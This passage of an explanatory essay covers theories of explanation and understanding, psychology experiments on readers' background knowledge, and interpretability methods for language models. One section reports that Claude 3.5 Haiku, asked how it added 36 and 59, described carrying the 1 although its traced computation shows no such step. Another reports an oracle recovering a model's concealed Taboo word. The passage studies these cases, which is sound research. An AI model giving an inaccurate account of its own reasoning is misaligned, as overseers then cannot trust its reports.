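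The reply works well for the claim about background. Whether the visitor has taken in the explanation depends on facts about him, but he may be wrong about it, and a few what-if questions will expose the mistake. The reply also works for intelligibility, because a teacher can check whether a student can predict, before calculating, whether the pressure will rise or fall.

Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected in 1987 that van Fraassen puts no real limit on what a questioner may treat as relevant. If the questioner thinks the positions of the stars at a person's birth are relevant to the date of his death, then a correct statement about the stars would seem to explain why President Kennedy died when he did. The natural remedy is to let the questioner choose the question but not what made a difference to the outcome. She may ask why Kennedy died on that day and not another, but if the stars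 made no difference, they are not part of any answer. This preserves some of the objectivity Hempel wanted, because whether the stars made a difference doesn't depend on who is asking.

Malfatti's model faces a similar problem. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a self-proclaimed psychic who sees a stranger trip and believes he caused it. His friends and family have always humoured him, so he has some reason to think he has psychic powers. The stranger's fall fits very well with his other beliefs, because it agrees with them and he could have derived it from them, yet he doesn't understand why the stranger fell. Malfatti recognises that her basic model may seem too subjective and needs strengthening. An obvious fix is to require that the beliefs the fact fits into be largely true. Fit would still be relative to the reader, but the psychic would not meet this requirement, however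 satisfied he felt.

Hempel's comparison of explanations with proofs also leaves out why people want explanations. Jaegwon Kim argued that we try to explain things because we want to understand them, so a theory of explanation that ignores understanding misses the point of explaining. Even mathematicians want more from a proof than validity. A writer therefore needs to check separately whether an explanation is correct and whether it helps its readers understand.

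### Whether one person can pass understanding to another

Knowledge often passes easily from one person to another. If a clerk who knows that the next train leaves at 4.15 tells a traveller so, the traveller normally knows it too. Philosophers call this transmission by testimony, where "testimony" covers any case of telling somebody something. If understanding needs as much from the reader as the baseball example suggests, perhaps nobody can transmit it this way.

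Hazlett, in *Understanding and Testimony*, uses "pessimists" for those who think that telling can't transmit understanding in the same sense in which it transmits propositional knowledge, and "optimists" for their opponents. Pessimism, if true, is evidence against reductionism. Greco points out that it is a particular problem for the view that understanding is knowledge of causes. Almost everybody agrees that telling people things can give them knowledge, so on that view it should also be able to give them understanding.

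Myles Burnyeat, a scholar of ancient philosophy, gave one of the best-known statements of pessimism about conveying understanding. He thought a pupil could know on a teacher's word that a proof works without seeing how. Seeing how, he wrote, "is something one can only do for oneself." Linda Zagzebski agrees that nobody can pass on the act of seeing a connection. She thinks a good teacher can only recreate the conditions that produce understanding and hope that the student acquires it. Alison Hills compares understanding to abilities such as swimming or riding a bicycle, which hardly anyone learns just by listening to an explanation. She argues that if understanding why something is so involves an ability to draw conclusions about new cases, it should be about as hard to acquire from somebody's words.

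Grimm (2019), in *Transmitting Understanding and Know-How*, thinks pessimists about transmitting understanding have chosen their examples badly, because they compare easy knowledge, such as where a university is, with difficult understanding, such as that of quantum mechanics. But someone who asks a friend why he is late and hears "Traffic" now understands why. Grimm also describes waiting at Paddington Station for a train to King's Cross when a voice announced that a passenger's illness had delayed it and told people which stairs to take to a replacement bus. Everybody on the platform understood the delay and found the bus.

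Grimm argues that the people on the platform gained some understanding, even if very little, since they didn't know what the illness was or how it had stopped the train. He compares this to passing on a mild case of flu, which is still passing on the flu. The passengers could also rule out a strike, a terrorist incident and faulty equipment. Xingming Hu similarly argues that knowing the cause of something already involves a low degree of understanding why it happened, so telling someone the cause transmits that much understanding.

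However, Grimm himself says that the answer in the traffic example fits into what the listener already understands about roads, cars and delays. A pessimist can therefore say that the friend transmitted only the fact that there was traffic, and that the listener connected traffic to lateness so quickly that she didn't notice. If so, the example shows only that some connections are easy to see.

The optimists' best answer is that a listener also has to do some work to gain knowledge. Boyd accepts that nobody can grasp a connection for someone else, but points out that nobody can form a belief for someone else either, and we still say that knowledge passes from speaker to hearer. In Grimm's examples, the hearer may have to do a lot. If Carlo tells Robin that phonemes can take variant allophones, she will learn this only if she has some idea of what phonemes and allophones are. If Matt tells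 a hungry guest that there isn't any food, she has to work out that he doesn't mean anywhere in the world, and perhaps that he isn't counting his housemate's food. Hazlett adds that hearers have to judge whether a speaker is sincere and likely to be right.

Boyd thinks that for a listener with enough background, grasping takes no more effort than following what the speaker says. An experienced boxer may hear that fighting a left-hander is just like fighting a right-hander, except that you have to counter the left hand instead of the right. She understands at once how to do it, while a beginner who hears the same words still has to work it out, perhaps by sparring. According to Boyd, the boxer acquires this understanding directly from what she hears. Malfatti (2020), in *Can Testimony Transmit Understanding?*, likewise rejects the standard arguments for pessimism, including the one that understanding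 requires greater effort. But her 2019 paper maintains that, apart from the easy cases Boyd describes, understanding is usually harder to gain from others than knowledge is.

Hazlett replies to Hills that these abilities are consequences of understanding, not parts of it. Someone can predict the effects of a climate policy because she understands why the climate is changing. If Hazlett is right, a teacher who transmits understanding doesn't also have to transmit the abilities, just as the clerk doesn't have to transmit the traveller's ability to infer that 4.20 will be too late. Whether this reply works depends on what understanding is. It fits the view that understanding is a mental model and Hills's abilities are signs of it, but Hills would reject that view.

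Hazlett also doubts that practice is the only way to acquire an ability. The chef Jacques Pépin teaches a way to test how well done meat is. If you touch your thumb lightly with your index finger, the muscle below the thumb feels like rare meat. Adding the middle, ring and little fingers in turn makes it feel like medium rare, medium and well done meat. A cook can use the method successfully the first time. Adam Carter and Ted Poston say that in similar cases the learner already had a general skill and has only received information about how to apply it. Grimm finds this implausible for a beginner who mixes her first cocktail by following instructions, because the only general skill she brings is following directions, and it would be strange to count every recipe as a refinement of that skill.

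Both sides agree that the recipient needs the right concepts. The pessimists' example of the boy and the faulty wiring depends on his having no idea how wiring could start a fire, and Grimm quotes Aristotle as saying that all teaching by reasoning presupposes some earlier knowledge. Both sides also agree that the recipient has to make the connection herself. They still disagree, partly over the word "transmit". Grimm observes that if I hand you a corkscrew in pieces, you may reasonably deny that I have given you a corkscrew. A pessimist will say the same about understanding that the hearer has to assemble. Grimm answers that hearers always have to assemble something, even when they acquire simple knowledge. Hazlett shows that the word "testimony" causes a similar problem. If it means only asserting a proposition for somebody to believe, it excludes comparisons, demonstrations and the questions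 and answers of ordinary conversation, which are how people usually explain things.

There is also a substantive disagreement about hearers who have the concepts but still don't see the connection. Mathematics provides a clear case, though Hazlett leaves mathematical understanding aside because it raises questions of its own. The sums 1, 1 + 3, 1 + 3 + 5 and 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 are the square numbers 1, 4, 9 and 16. A teacher tells two pupils that this happens because each new odd number is exactly enough to put a border along two sides of the previous square. Both know what odd numbers, squares and borders are, and both believe her. One pupil sees that a square four dots wide needs four more dots along one side, four along another and one in the corner, which makes nine, the next odd number. The other accepts that the border is the reason, but can't say how many dots to add to a square ten dots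 wide.

The teacher has given both pupils the same true proposition, so a pessimist will say that she transmitted knowledge to both and understanding to neither. Boyd can answer that the explanation was easy for one pupil and hard for the other because they already had different skills. That is probably right, but Grimm's rule that transmission is easy when the recipient is "appropriately primed" can't fail if the only evidence that a pupil was primed is that the explanation worked. The rule then gives a teacher no help in deciding what to say. To make it informative, someone has to find out what the pupils can do before the lesson, predict which will gain from it, and then test the prediction by asking both how many dots come next.

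## What experiments on readers show

Since the early 1970s, psychologists have run experiments much like the one proposed for the two pupils. They measure what people know beforehand, give them something to read, and test what they remember and what they can work out. In some experiments they also rewrite the text to see whether a version that helps beginners helps everyone.

### The textbase and the situation model

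A newspaper might print this about a baseball game: "With one out and Diaz on third base, Lopez hit a long fly ball. The left fielder caught it. Diaz scored." A reader who has never seen baseball can say who caught the ball. A fan also knows, without being told, that two players are now out, because the catch put Lopez out, and that Diaz had to wait for the catch before he ran home.

The psychologist Walter Kintsch and his colleagues describe this difference in terms of what each reader has in memory. Graesser and Zwaan explain that Kintsch's models distinguish three levels. The surface code is the exact wording, which readers usually keep only for the clause they are reading. The textbase consists of the propositions the text states, without their wording, plus the few inferences needed to connect them, such as that "it" is the ball. The situation model is a mental representation of what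 the text is about, in this case the players, where they are and what they are doing. The visitor has a reasonable textbase but hardly any situation model. In Greco's terms, a situation model is a vehicle of understanding, and the game is the object.

Wolfe and Bowdle (2024), in *Textbase and situation model representations as educational constructs*, write that the distinction has profoundly influenced four decades of research into how people process texts. Zwaan and Radvansky (1998) report that many researchers had come to equate comprehending a text with building a coherent situation model of it. By that standard, someone who could recite all three sentences about Diaz might not have comprehended them.

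Researchers can't observe either representation, so they infer both from what readers do. To test the textbase, they ask readers to recall the passage or answer questions that a single sentence answers, such as who caught the ball. To test the situation model, they ask questions that require readers to combine several sentences or add something they already knew, such as how many players are out. They may also test it by having readers solve problems, sort key words into groups, or act out the events with figures. No test measures only one of the two. For example, a fan who had forgotten the second sentence might still guess that a fielder caught the ball, because Diaz had to wait.

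An early experiment by John Bransford, Richard Barclay and Jeffery Franks shows why psychologists wanted a level beyond the textbase. People heard that three turtles were resting on a floating log and that a fish swam beneath them. Later, many thought they had heard that the fish swam beneath the log. People seldom made the corresponding mistake when they had heard that the turtles were beside the log. In that case, a fish beneath the turtles need not be beneath the log. Zwaan and Radvansky say a possible explanation for such findings is that people store a model of the scene and consult it when asked what they heard.

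### Passages that need a topic or a picture

Bransford and Marcia Johnson's *Contextual Prerequisites for Understanding* (1972) tested how much a reader's understanding depends on knowing what a passage is about. In one experiment, 50 high school students in five groups of ten listened to a passage about balloons, a closed window, a break in a wire and a fellow who could shout but not loudly enough. The sentences are grammatical and the words are common, but most people can't tell what is going on. A picture makes the situation clear by showing a man in the street serenading a woman at a high window, with balloons holding his loudspeaker up beside her.

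Students who saw this picture before they heard the passage recalled 8.0 of its 14 ideas on average. Those who heard the passage without a picture recalled 3.6, or 3.8 if they heard it twice. Students who saw the picture after the passage also recalled 3.6. The remaining group first saw a picture of the same objects arranged differently. Nail IB's *The Power of Context in Text Comprehension Bransford & Johnson's Study*, a set of notes for psychology students, gives their average as 4.0. These students could picture the balloons, the wire and the loudspeaker, but didn't know how they fitted together.

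A few words can have the same effect as the picture. Psychology Rocks' *Bransford and Johnson (1972)* reproduces the opening of another passage: "The procedure is actually quite simple. First you arrange things into different groups." The passage makes sense once the reader knows it is about washing clothes. Here too, people who were told the topic beforehand recalled about twice as much as those who were never told, while being told afterwards didn't help.

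Bransford and Johnson wrote these passages to be obscure, so little can be inferred from the size of the effect about ordinary explanations, which usually name their topic. The experiments do show that a reader can know every word in a passage, and follow the grammar of every sentence, without forming a model of what the passage describes. They also measured recall, which evidently depends on more than the textbase, since people remember sentences much better when they know what situation the sentences describe.

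### Good and poor readers who know baseball

The picture gave students missing background just before they needed it. Recht and Leslie (1988), in *Effect of Prior Knowledge on Good and Poor Readers' Memory of Text*, studied background that readers had acquired long before. They gave all 624 seventh- and eighth-grade pupils at an American school a multiple-choice test on baseball, and teachers read the questions aloud so that poor readers wouldn't lose marks for their reading. From the pupils who scored above the 70th or below the 30th percentile in both baseball knowledge and reading comprehension, they chose 64 and divided them into four groups of 16.

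Each pupil silently read a 625-word account of half an inning, split into five parts. After each part, the pupil moved wooden players around a model field to show what had happened, then described it aloud. At the end, the pupil summarised the whole passage. To score the descriptions, the researchers divided the text into 197 propositions, each expressing a single idea and containing a verb and its noun.

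| Group | Correct moves (of 40) | Ideas retold (of 197) | Ideas in summary (of 197) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good readers, high knowledge | 31.4 | 131.5 | 35.3 |
| Poor readers, high knowledge | 27.5 | 113.8 | 30.4 |
| Good readers, low knowledge | 18.8 | 68.4 | 14.5 |
| Poor readers, low knowledge | 13.9 | 48.4 | 12.8 |

The poor readers who knew baseball did much better than the good readers who didn't. They made fewer mistakes with the figures, 0.7 on average against 2.2, and their summaries were closer to those of seven semi-professional players who did the same tasks. Knowledge had a clear effect on every measure. When Recht and Leslie tested all eight measures together, reading ability had no statistically significant effect, and they concluded that knowledge can compensate for poor reading.

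Teachers and writers often cite this as "the baseball study", though Seidenberg Reading's *Some context on context* (2020) says many of them know only a simplified, second-hand version. The study was small, and its published averages do not support the stronger claim that reading ability made no difference. On every measure in the table, good readers beat poor readers with the same level of knowledge. Averaged over the two levels, good readers retold about 19 more ideas than poor readers, while pupils who knew baseball retold about 64 more than pupils who didn't. A separate test of reading ability for the number of ideas retold, calculated from the published averages and error term, gives F(1, 60) = 7.2. This would be significant at the 5 per cent level, but not after a strict correction for the eight measures. Knowledge therefore mattered much more than reading skill here, but reading skill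 probably mattered too.

The researchers also could not assign baseball knowledge at random. Boys made up 22 of the 32 pupils with high knowledge and 10 of the 32 with low knowledge, and pupils who know a lot about baseball presumably enjoy reading about it more. Pupils may also have made some of the correct moves because they knew what usually happens after a hit. The study can't rule this out, because every group read the passage before moving the figures.

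Other experiments support the finding about knowledge but not the one about reading skill. Recht and Leslie cite a 1979 experiment by Chiesi, Spilich and Voss, in which adults who knew more about baseball remembered more of an account of half an inning that they heard than equally good readers who knew less. But in a 1979 study by Taylor, good third-grade readers recalled unfamiliar texts better than poor readers did. Recht and Leslie suggest that even children who know little about baseball are more familiar with it than with the subjects of such texts. If so, reading skill should matter more when the subject is completely new to the reader.

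Wrong background knowledge can also hinder learning. *Learning New Information from Text* compared items on which readers already had a correct belief, a wrong belief or no belief. Both average and poor readers learned completely new information more easily than they corrected mistakes. When the text contradicted what they believed, they tended to answer from the belief instead of the text. Someone who thinks a walk to first base in baseball is a reward for good batting may therefore be harder to teach than someone who has no idea what it is for, though both would score zero on a pretest that counts only right answers.

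### When a less explicit text works better

If readers with little background fail to understand a text because it leaves too much unsaid, the writer can add what is missing. Researchers make a text more coherent by replacing pronouns with nouns, defining terms, adding words such as "because", and stating how each part relates to the main topic. A sparse text on heart disease might read, "The valve does not close fully. The heart works harder." A more explicit version would add that some of the blood leaks back, so the heart has to pump it again.

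In *Are Good Texts Always Better?* (1996), Danielle McNamara, Eileen Kintsch, Nancy Butler Songer and Walter Kintsch tested whether more coherent and explanatory texts help readers. In their first experiment, junior high school students read one of three versions of a biology text, and did better with the more coherent and explanatory versions. In the second, students read one of four versions of a text, which differed separately in the links between neighbouring sentences and in the signals of overall structure. The researchers also took account of how much each student already knew, and tested the students with free recall, written questions and a key-word sorting task.

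All the students, whatever they already knew, did better with the explicit version on questions that the text answered directly. Harder questions asked them to use the text to solve problems, to connect its separate parts, or to connect it with other knowledge. *Expertise Reversal Effect and Its Implications for Learner-Tailored Instruction* (Kalyuga, 2007) reports that on these questions, students who knew little still did better with the explicit version. Students who knew more did better with the sparsest version, even though the explicit one had better conveyed to them what the text said.

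McNamara and colleagues' explanation is that a sparse text makes knowledgeable readers work out the connections for themselves. They conclude that overly explicit writing prevents readers from actively processing a text. *How less clarity could improve active processing* (Editing Research, 2022) suggests that a textbook might leave out some words like "therefore" so that students have to make the connection. This would be poor advice for a textbook read mostly by beginners, because McNamara and colleagues found that beginners needed the text to state the connections.

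It's hard to say how large the sparse text's advantage was. Kalyuga left the experiment out of his table of results because the paper didn't report enough data to calculate comparable effects. Tenaha O'Reilly and McNamara later narrowed the finding in *Reversing the Reverse Cohesion Effect* (2007), for which they gave 143 college students either an explicit or a sparse science text. They reported that, among knowledgeable students, only the less skilled readers gained from the sparse version, while the skilled readers did better with the explicit one. Perhaps skilled readers process any text actively, while less skilled readers do so only when gaps force them to.

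### The expertise reversal effect

Education researchers have found a similar pattern, which they call the expertise reversal effect, with many kinds of material. Help that benefits novices stops benefiting more experienced people and may hold them back. Kalyuga's review gives results as effect sizes. An effect size is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores are spread. In this selection from his table, a positive number means that people learned more with the extra help, and a negative number means that they learned more without it.

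| Extra help and its alternative | Novices | More experienced learners |
|---|---|---|
| Wiring diagram with explanatory text, or the diagram alone (fault-finding test) | 1.89 | −0.88 |
| Animated diagram with narration, or the diagram alone | 1.18 | −0.62 |
| Worked examples in coordinate geometry, or problems to solve | 1.20 | −0.36 |
| Definitions just above unfamiliar words, or a glossary at the end | 1.08 | −0.79 |

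Unlike the baseball study, the wiring experiment, which Kalyuga, Chandler and Sweller published in 1998, followed the same trainees through a period of intensive training. At the start, they learned best from diagrams with the explanations written into them. After the training, they learned better from the diagram alone and found it easier to process. The difference between novices and experts therefore did not come only from comparing different people.

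The experiments on glossaries are closer to ordinary reading. In 1998, Yeung and colleagues found that fifth-grade pupils understood a text better with definitions printed directly above the difficult words. University students understood it better with a glossary at the end, which they could ignore. The effects were modest, at 0.30 for the pupils and −0.53 for the university students. Yeung repeated the comparison with school and university students in 1999 and found the larger effects shown in the table, although only 17 of the more experienced readers took part.

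The pattern doesn't always appear. When Tuovinen and Sweller compared worked examples with free exploration for students learning a database program, the examples helped novices more, but they found no difference for more knowledgeable students. Lee and colleagues tested a simulation of the gas law with and without added pictures, such as a burner for temperature. When students had to think about two quantities at a time, the pictures helped those who knew little science, while those who knew more did better with words and numbers alone. When students had to think about temperature, pressure and volume together, the pictures helped both groups. So whether a reader counts as an expert may depend on how hard the page is, even within one subject.

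A review like Kalyuga's covers the studies its author considers relevant, so it may exaggerate how common or large the effect is. The most recent meta-analysis, by Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod in 2025, combined 176 effect sizes from 60 studies with almost 6,000 participants. According to Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All*, an article for teachers, people with little prior knowledge learned more from teaching with a lot of support (average effect 0.505), while people with more prior knowledge learned more from teaching with little support (average effect −0.428). If scores follow a bell curve, the average novice with a lot of support would do better than about 69 per cent of novices with little, and the average experienced learner with little support would do better than about 67 per cent of those with a lot.

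These effects are smaller than those in the wiring experiment, but they also go in opposite directions. They were strongest in higher education and weaker in languages and the humanities, where reading is a large part of learning. The meta-analysis covers many kinds of support, so the effect of adding a paragraph to an explanation may differ in size.

The effect size compares two ways of teaching, so even when it is negative, experts may have understood more after either lesson than before it. There is also no fixed amount of knowledge at which support starts to do harm. Learning and the Brain points out that prior knowledge and support both vary continuously, and advises teachers to begin a unit with questions that show roughly how much their students already know.

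Kalyuga thinks sparse text helps experts by saving them work, whereas McNamara explains the reversal by the extra work it makes them do. Kalyuga starts from the fact that people can keep only a few new items in mind at once. Support helps novices because it saves them from searching for connections at random. Experts already have the connections in long-term memory, so they have to compare the explanation on the page with what they know, and this uses up attention they could have given to something new.

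In the wiring study and the 1998 glossary study, experts rated the versions with less explanation as easier, which supports Kalyuga's explanation. But people may be poor judges of their own mental effort, and neither study used McNamara's text. Both explanations could also be true of different readers. Repeating what an expert already knows wastes her time, while stating something she could have inferred may deprive her of useful practice.

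### Whether a situation model is a longer list

The experiments show that different readers form different models of what the same sentences describe. Remembering a text also differs from drawing conclusions from it, since a change to the text can improve one while harming the other. One could interpret these results as showing that understanding is more than propositional knowledge, with the textbase as the knowledge and the situation model as the understanding.

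A reductionist can reply that the situation model is just more knowledge. The fan who reads about Diaz knows that two players are out and that Diaz waited for the catch, and both are propositions. Recht and Leslie's scoring supports this reply, since they gave a pupil one point for each correct move with the wooden figures, and anybody could state each move in a sentence. The experiment with the turtles may suggest that the mind stores the scene in a form more like a model field than a list, but that wouldn't show that sentences can't state what the model represents.

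In Bransford and Johnson's experiment, students who saw the picture after the passage recalled less than half as much as students who saw it first, though both groups received the same sentences and the same picture. The students who saw it late had probably forgotten much of the passage before the picture could help. If so, the two groups no longer knew the same propositions, and the comparison can't show what understanding involves beyond knowing them. To test that, researchers would have to let everyone keep the text and then ask them what follows from it.

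Even then, the choice of questions would matter. If the examiner only used a fixed set, someone like Max, who memorised what the lamp does in every case, could learn all the answers in advance. The insufficiency claim is about an open-ended supply of further questions, such as what Diaz should have done if the fielder had dropped the ball. A test can include a sample of these, as simulation tests of explanations of AI models are meant to do. But when someone answers a new question, the test can't show whether they already knew the answer implicitly or worked it out on the spot. The ability claim has the same problem when it relies on inference questions.

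McNamara's experiment is the most interesting for the philosophical dispute, because the explicit text stated connections that the sparse text left out. Some readers apparently gained more from working out a connection than from reading it. This would fit Kelp's view that understanding depends on how a person's beliefs are based on one another. A reader who works out that a leaking valve makes the heart pump harder believes it because of what she knows about valves, whereas one who reads it may believe it because she trusts the book. But the readers of the sparse text may have worked out further facts too, in which case they simply knew more. Researchers could try to separate these possibilities by checking that both groups can state every relevant connection, and then asking them about a kind of valve that neither text mentioned.

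## What explanations of a model's internals contain

Researchers who explain a neural network are often unsure whether the connection they describe exists, whereas a textbook author who leaves out how a leaking valve strains the heart knows the connection and can put it back. A network's weights and activations are only numbers, and putting them into words always involves guesses. The methods also differ in how much detail they give, with some producing single words or phrases, others diagrams, and the newest whole paragraphs.

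### Phrases attached to features

A single unit in a neural network usually responds to many unrelated things. A common hypothesis is that a model represents more things than it has units, so the patterns for different things overlap. To separate these patterns, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to learn a long list of patterns and rebuild each activation from only a few of them.

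Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, and the list contains the patterns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation (3, 4) is three times the first pattern plus four times the second, but it is also five times the third. Training penalises the autoencoder for using many patterns at once, so it will use the third alone. Researchers then treat that pattern as a feature, with a strength of 5 on this input.

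This method takes a large collection of activations as input and outputs more numbers. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that nothing in the training rewards patterns that people can understand. Afterwards, a person or a language model looks at the texts on which a feature is strongest and writes a phrase describing what those texts have in common.

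A phrase such as "deadlines" doesn't state how the pattern relates to deadlines. The reader might take it to mean that the pattern is strong when the text mentions a deadline, that it makes the model more likely to write about deadlines, or that the model believes there is a deadline. Any of these could be true while the others are false.

Researchers usually test something like the first reading, by checking how well the label predicts the feature's strength on further text. Researchers at OpenAI, who automated the procedure in 2023, acknowledged that this test can't distinguish a label for what a feature does from a label for something that tends to accompany it. If the deadlines in the test texts always come with dates, a feature that responds to dates will pass as a feature for deadlines. Šekrst and Geld mention an image classifier that identified horses almost perfectly because many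 of the horse pictures carried a copyright tag. Anyone who described it as recognising the shape of a horse would have predicted its answers well as long as the tags remained.

### Attribution graphs

Even a correct label for a feature leaves out how the rest of the model uses it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tried to show how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic language model, uses its features. Each of their attribution graphs is a diagram of how the model answered one prompt. Each point is a feature or group of features, and each arrow shows that one affected another.

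One prompt was an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas strengthen features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce "Austin". An arrow between two labelled points represents a claim that can be true or false, such as "the Texas features helped to produce 'Austin' on this prompt".

The companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, describes how the researchers trace these steps in a "replacement model" rather than in the original. The replacement model has more readable parts in place of some of the original ones, and for Claude 3.5 Haiku it had 30 million features. It doesn't reproduce the original's activations exactly, so the graph includes "error nodes" for the differences, which nobody can interpret. The replacement model also copies the original's attention patterns, which determine which earlier words the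 model draws on, without explaining them. The researchers then remove the less important points and arrows from the graph and group similar features by hand.

The graph is therefore only a hypothesis about the original model, and Lindsey and colleagues test it by intervening on that model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, found using a prompt about Oakland, it answered "Sacramento". They had chosen their labels and groups before measuring these effects, so they couldn't fit the labels to the results. Their method of intervening guarantees some of the agreement between the graph and the effects inside the model, so they give most weight to changes in the model's final output.

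These are good reasons to believe the graph of the Dallas prompt, but Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from those successes. A graph can also lack an important arrow. When the model had to find the opposite of "small", a crucial interaction ran through the attention patterns, where the method couldn't detect it. A reader can therefore rely more on the arrows the researchers tested than on the absence of others.

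### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answers that 36 + 59 is 95. The graph for this prompt has two main paths to this answer. The path for rough size runs from features for adding something near 57, through a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, to a feature for sums near 92. The path for the last digit runs from features for numbers that end in 9, through a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, to a feature for sums that end in 5.

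The labels come from pictures. The researchers gave the model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted each feature's strength on each sum as a dot in a 100-by-100 grid. A feature for sums near 92 would appear as a diagonal band, since pairs such as 30 and 62 or 45 and 47 lie along a diagonal. A feature for numbers ending in 6 and 9, in either order, would appear as 200 separate, evenly spaced dots. The width of the diagonal band shows the reader how close to 92 a sum must be, which the label "near 92" doesn't specify.

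The researchers also asked the model how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. They traced the answer in this longer conversation too, and found the same two paths. In their view, the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add through a different process, the automatic adjustment of its weights.

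The model's account is a good explanation of why 36 + 59 is 95, and a child could learn addition from it. It seems to be mostly wrong, though, about why the model wrote "95". The model does use 6 + 9, but the graph contains no step that carries a 1.

A reader who has memorized the graph can recite that one path gives a sum near 92, that the other gives a last digit of 5, and that both lead to 95. She may still not see how an approximate sum and a last digit determine the answer. The simplified diagram shows this step with arrows but doesn't give a rule for it. With some thought, she might supply one, such as "take the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92". The candidates 85, 95 and 105 are 7, 3 and 13 away, so the answer is 95. This rule simplifies what the network does, because features add to the scores of many possible answers at once, but it lets her predict the effect of changing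 a feature.

The table gives predictions for some imaginary interventions on this sum, from a reader who believes the model's own account and from one who understands the two paths.

| Intervention | If the model carries the 1 | If it combines two paths |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 95 |
| Replace "6 + 9" with "9 + 9" | 98 | 88 or 98 |
| Replace "6 + 9" with "1 + 2" | 83 | 93 |
| Replace "sum near 92" with "sum near 42" | no such step to change | 45 |

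In the third row, 1 + 2 leaves nothing to carry, so the carrying method adds 3 and 5 to get 8 tens. On the two-path account, the rough size is still "near 92", and the nearest number ending in 3 is 93. In the second row, 88 is 4 away from 92 and 98 is 6 away, and that label is too vague to decide between them. A reader who sees that the graph doesn't settle this understands it better than one who confidently gives a single answer.

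Lindsey and colleagues report an intervention of the second kind, but on a different prompt. The 6 + 9 feature is also active in some academic citations. To predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model in effect adds 36 to 1959, the year before the journal began, and gets 1995. After the researchers replaced the 6 + 9 feature with one for 9 + 9, the model predicted 1998.

This is good evidence that the feature supplies the last digit. It is weaker evidence against carrying, because 6 + 9 and 9 + 9 both carry a 1, so a model that used the school method would also have changed its answer to 1998. The main evidence against carrying is that the graph shows no carrying step, but these graphs are known to miss things. Replacing 6 + 9 with 1 + 2, which does not carry, would distinguish between the two accounts.

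In the table, both accounts predict the correct sum every time when there is no intervention. A reader who knows arithmetic but has never heard of features would do the same, so a simulation test made up of ordinary sums can't show whether a reader understands how this model adds. To test that, an examiner has to ask about interventions or about inputs on which the model makes mistakes.

### Lists of words

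An attribution graph takes a lot of human effort for each prompt. Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic describe a method that takes less in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For every word in a model's vocabulary, they calculate how much a small change in an activation would affect the model's tendency to produce that word, at that point or later in the text, averaged over a thousand sample texts. Applying the result to one activation gives a ranked list of the words it inclines the model to say.

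Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appeared high on the lists from the middle layers, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they swapped the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. They repeated this with 50 questions that also needed an unstated intermediate step. The swap produced the expected answer in 70 per cent of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and 54 per cent on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

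These lists also show the order of some calculations. When Claude Opus 4.5 processed the prompt (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 topped the lists in successive layers. But swapping one number word for another worked poorly. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model may compute with small numbers somewhere their method doesn't reach, or that the patterns for number words don't match the ones it computes with.

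A list of words states even less than a graph does. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" shows that these concepts are present but not how they fit together. Readers supply "a spider has eight legs" from what they already know about spiders. They will usually be right in this case, but they are more likely to go wrong when the list is about something unfamiliar or when the same words fit together in more than one way.

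### Propositions and attitudes

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) points out that the concepts "kill" and "humans" may both be active in a system that represents "kill humans" and in one that represents "don't kill humans". He concludes that knowing which concepts a system is using isn't enough. We also need to know which propositions it represents, and its attitude to each of them. For example, a system that believes lenders often refuse loans to a certain group is very different from one that has this as a goal.

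Chalmers proposes a long-term project he calls thought logging, which would record all of a system's most relevant attitudes over time. He doesn't want the project to depend on whether AI systems have minds, so he allows for attitudes in a thin sense. In this sense, a thermostat represents that the room is at 60 degrees and aims at 70. He also counts representations that aren't built like sentences, such as the map-like ones in a mouse's brain, as long as they represent the world as being a certain way.

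A log of a model's beliefs and goals, if one existed, would contain propositions about the model such as "it takes the user to be a child". A reader could memorise the entries and still not know what the model would do next. But most readers would probably gain more from this log than from an equally long list of features. People explain each other's behaviour by beliefs and goals every day, so they already know how to work out what a system with certain beliefs and goals is likely to do.

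The same background could mislead readers. A reader who learns that a model "knows that 6 + 9 is 15" will naturally assume that it carries the 1, which may be wrong. Chalmers accepts that researchers may have to replace ordinary terms such as "belief" with better ones. Readers would then have to learn how the new states combine before they could use the log.

### Answers in sentences from a second model

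Some researchers now train language models to describe another model's activations in words. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained models that take activations and a question in English, and answer in English. They tested one of these oracles on a model that had learned to play Taboo, where it had to get the user to guess the word "tree" without saying it. The oracle's answers identified both the secret word and what the model was trying to do.

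Activation oracles produce explanations as one or more statements, the form that makes it hardest to tell where a statement came from. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and then answer from that text. An oracle may also draw on its own knowledge, as *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) notes. If an activation contains only "Dallas" and somebody asks which state it represents, the oracle could answer "Texas" from its own knowledge of geography. The answer would be right about Dallas, but the other model might not have inferred Texas.

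Oracles learn from questions whose answers researchers already know. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train a model to explain activations without such questions. They make two copies of the model being explained. The first receives an activation and produces a few short paragraphs about it. The second reconstructs the activation from those paragraphs alone. The two copies improve together, and the first is rewarded when the reconstruction is close to the original activation.

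The researchers measure closeness by the fraction of variance explained,

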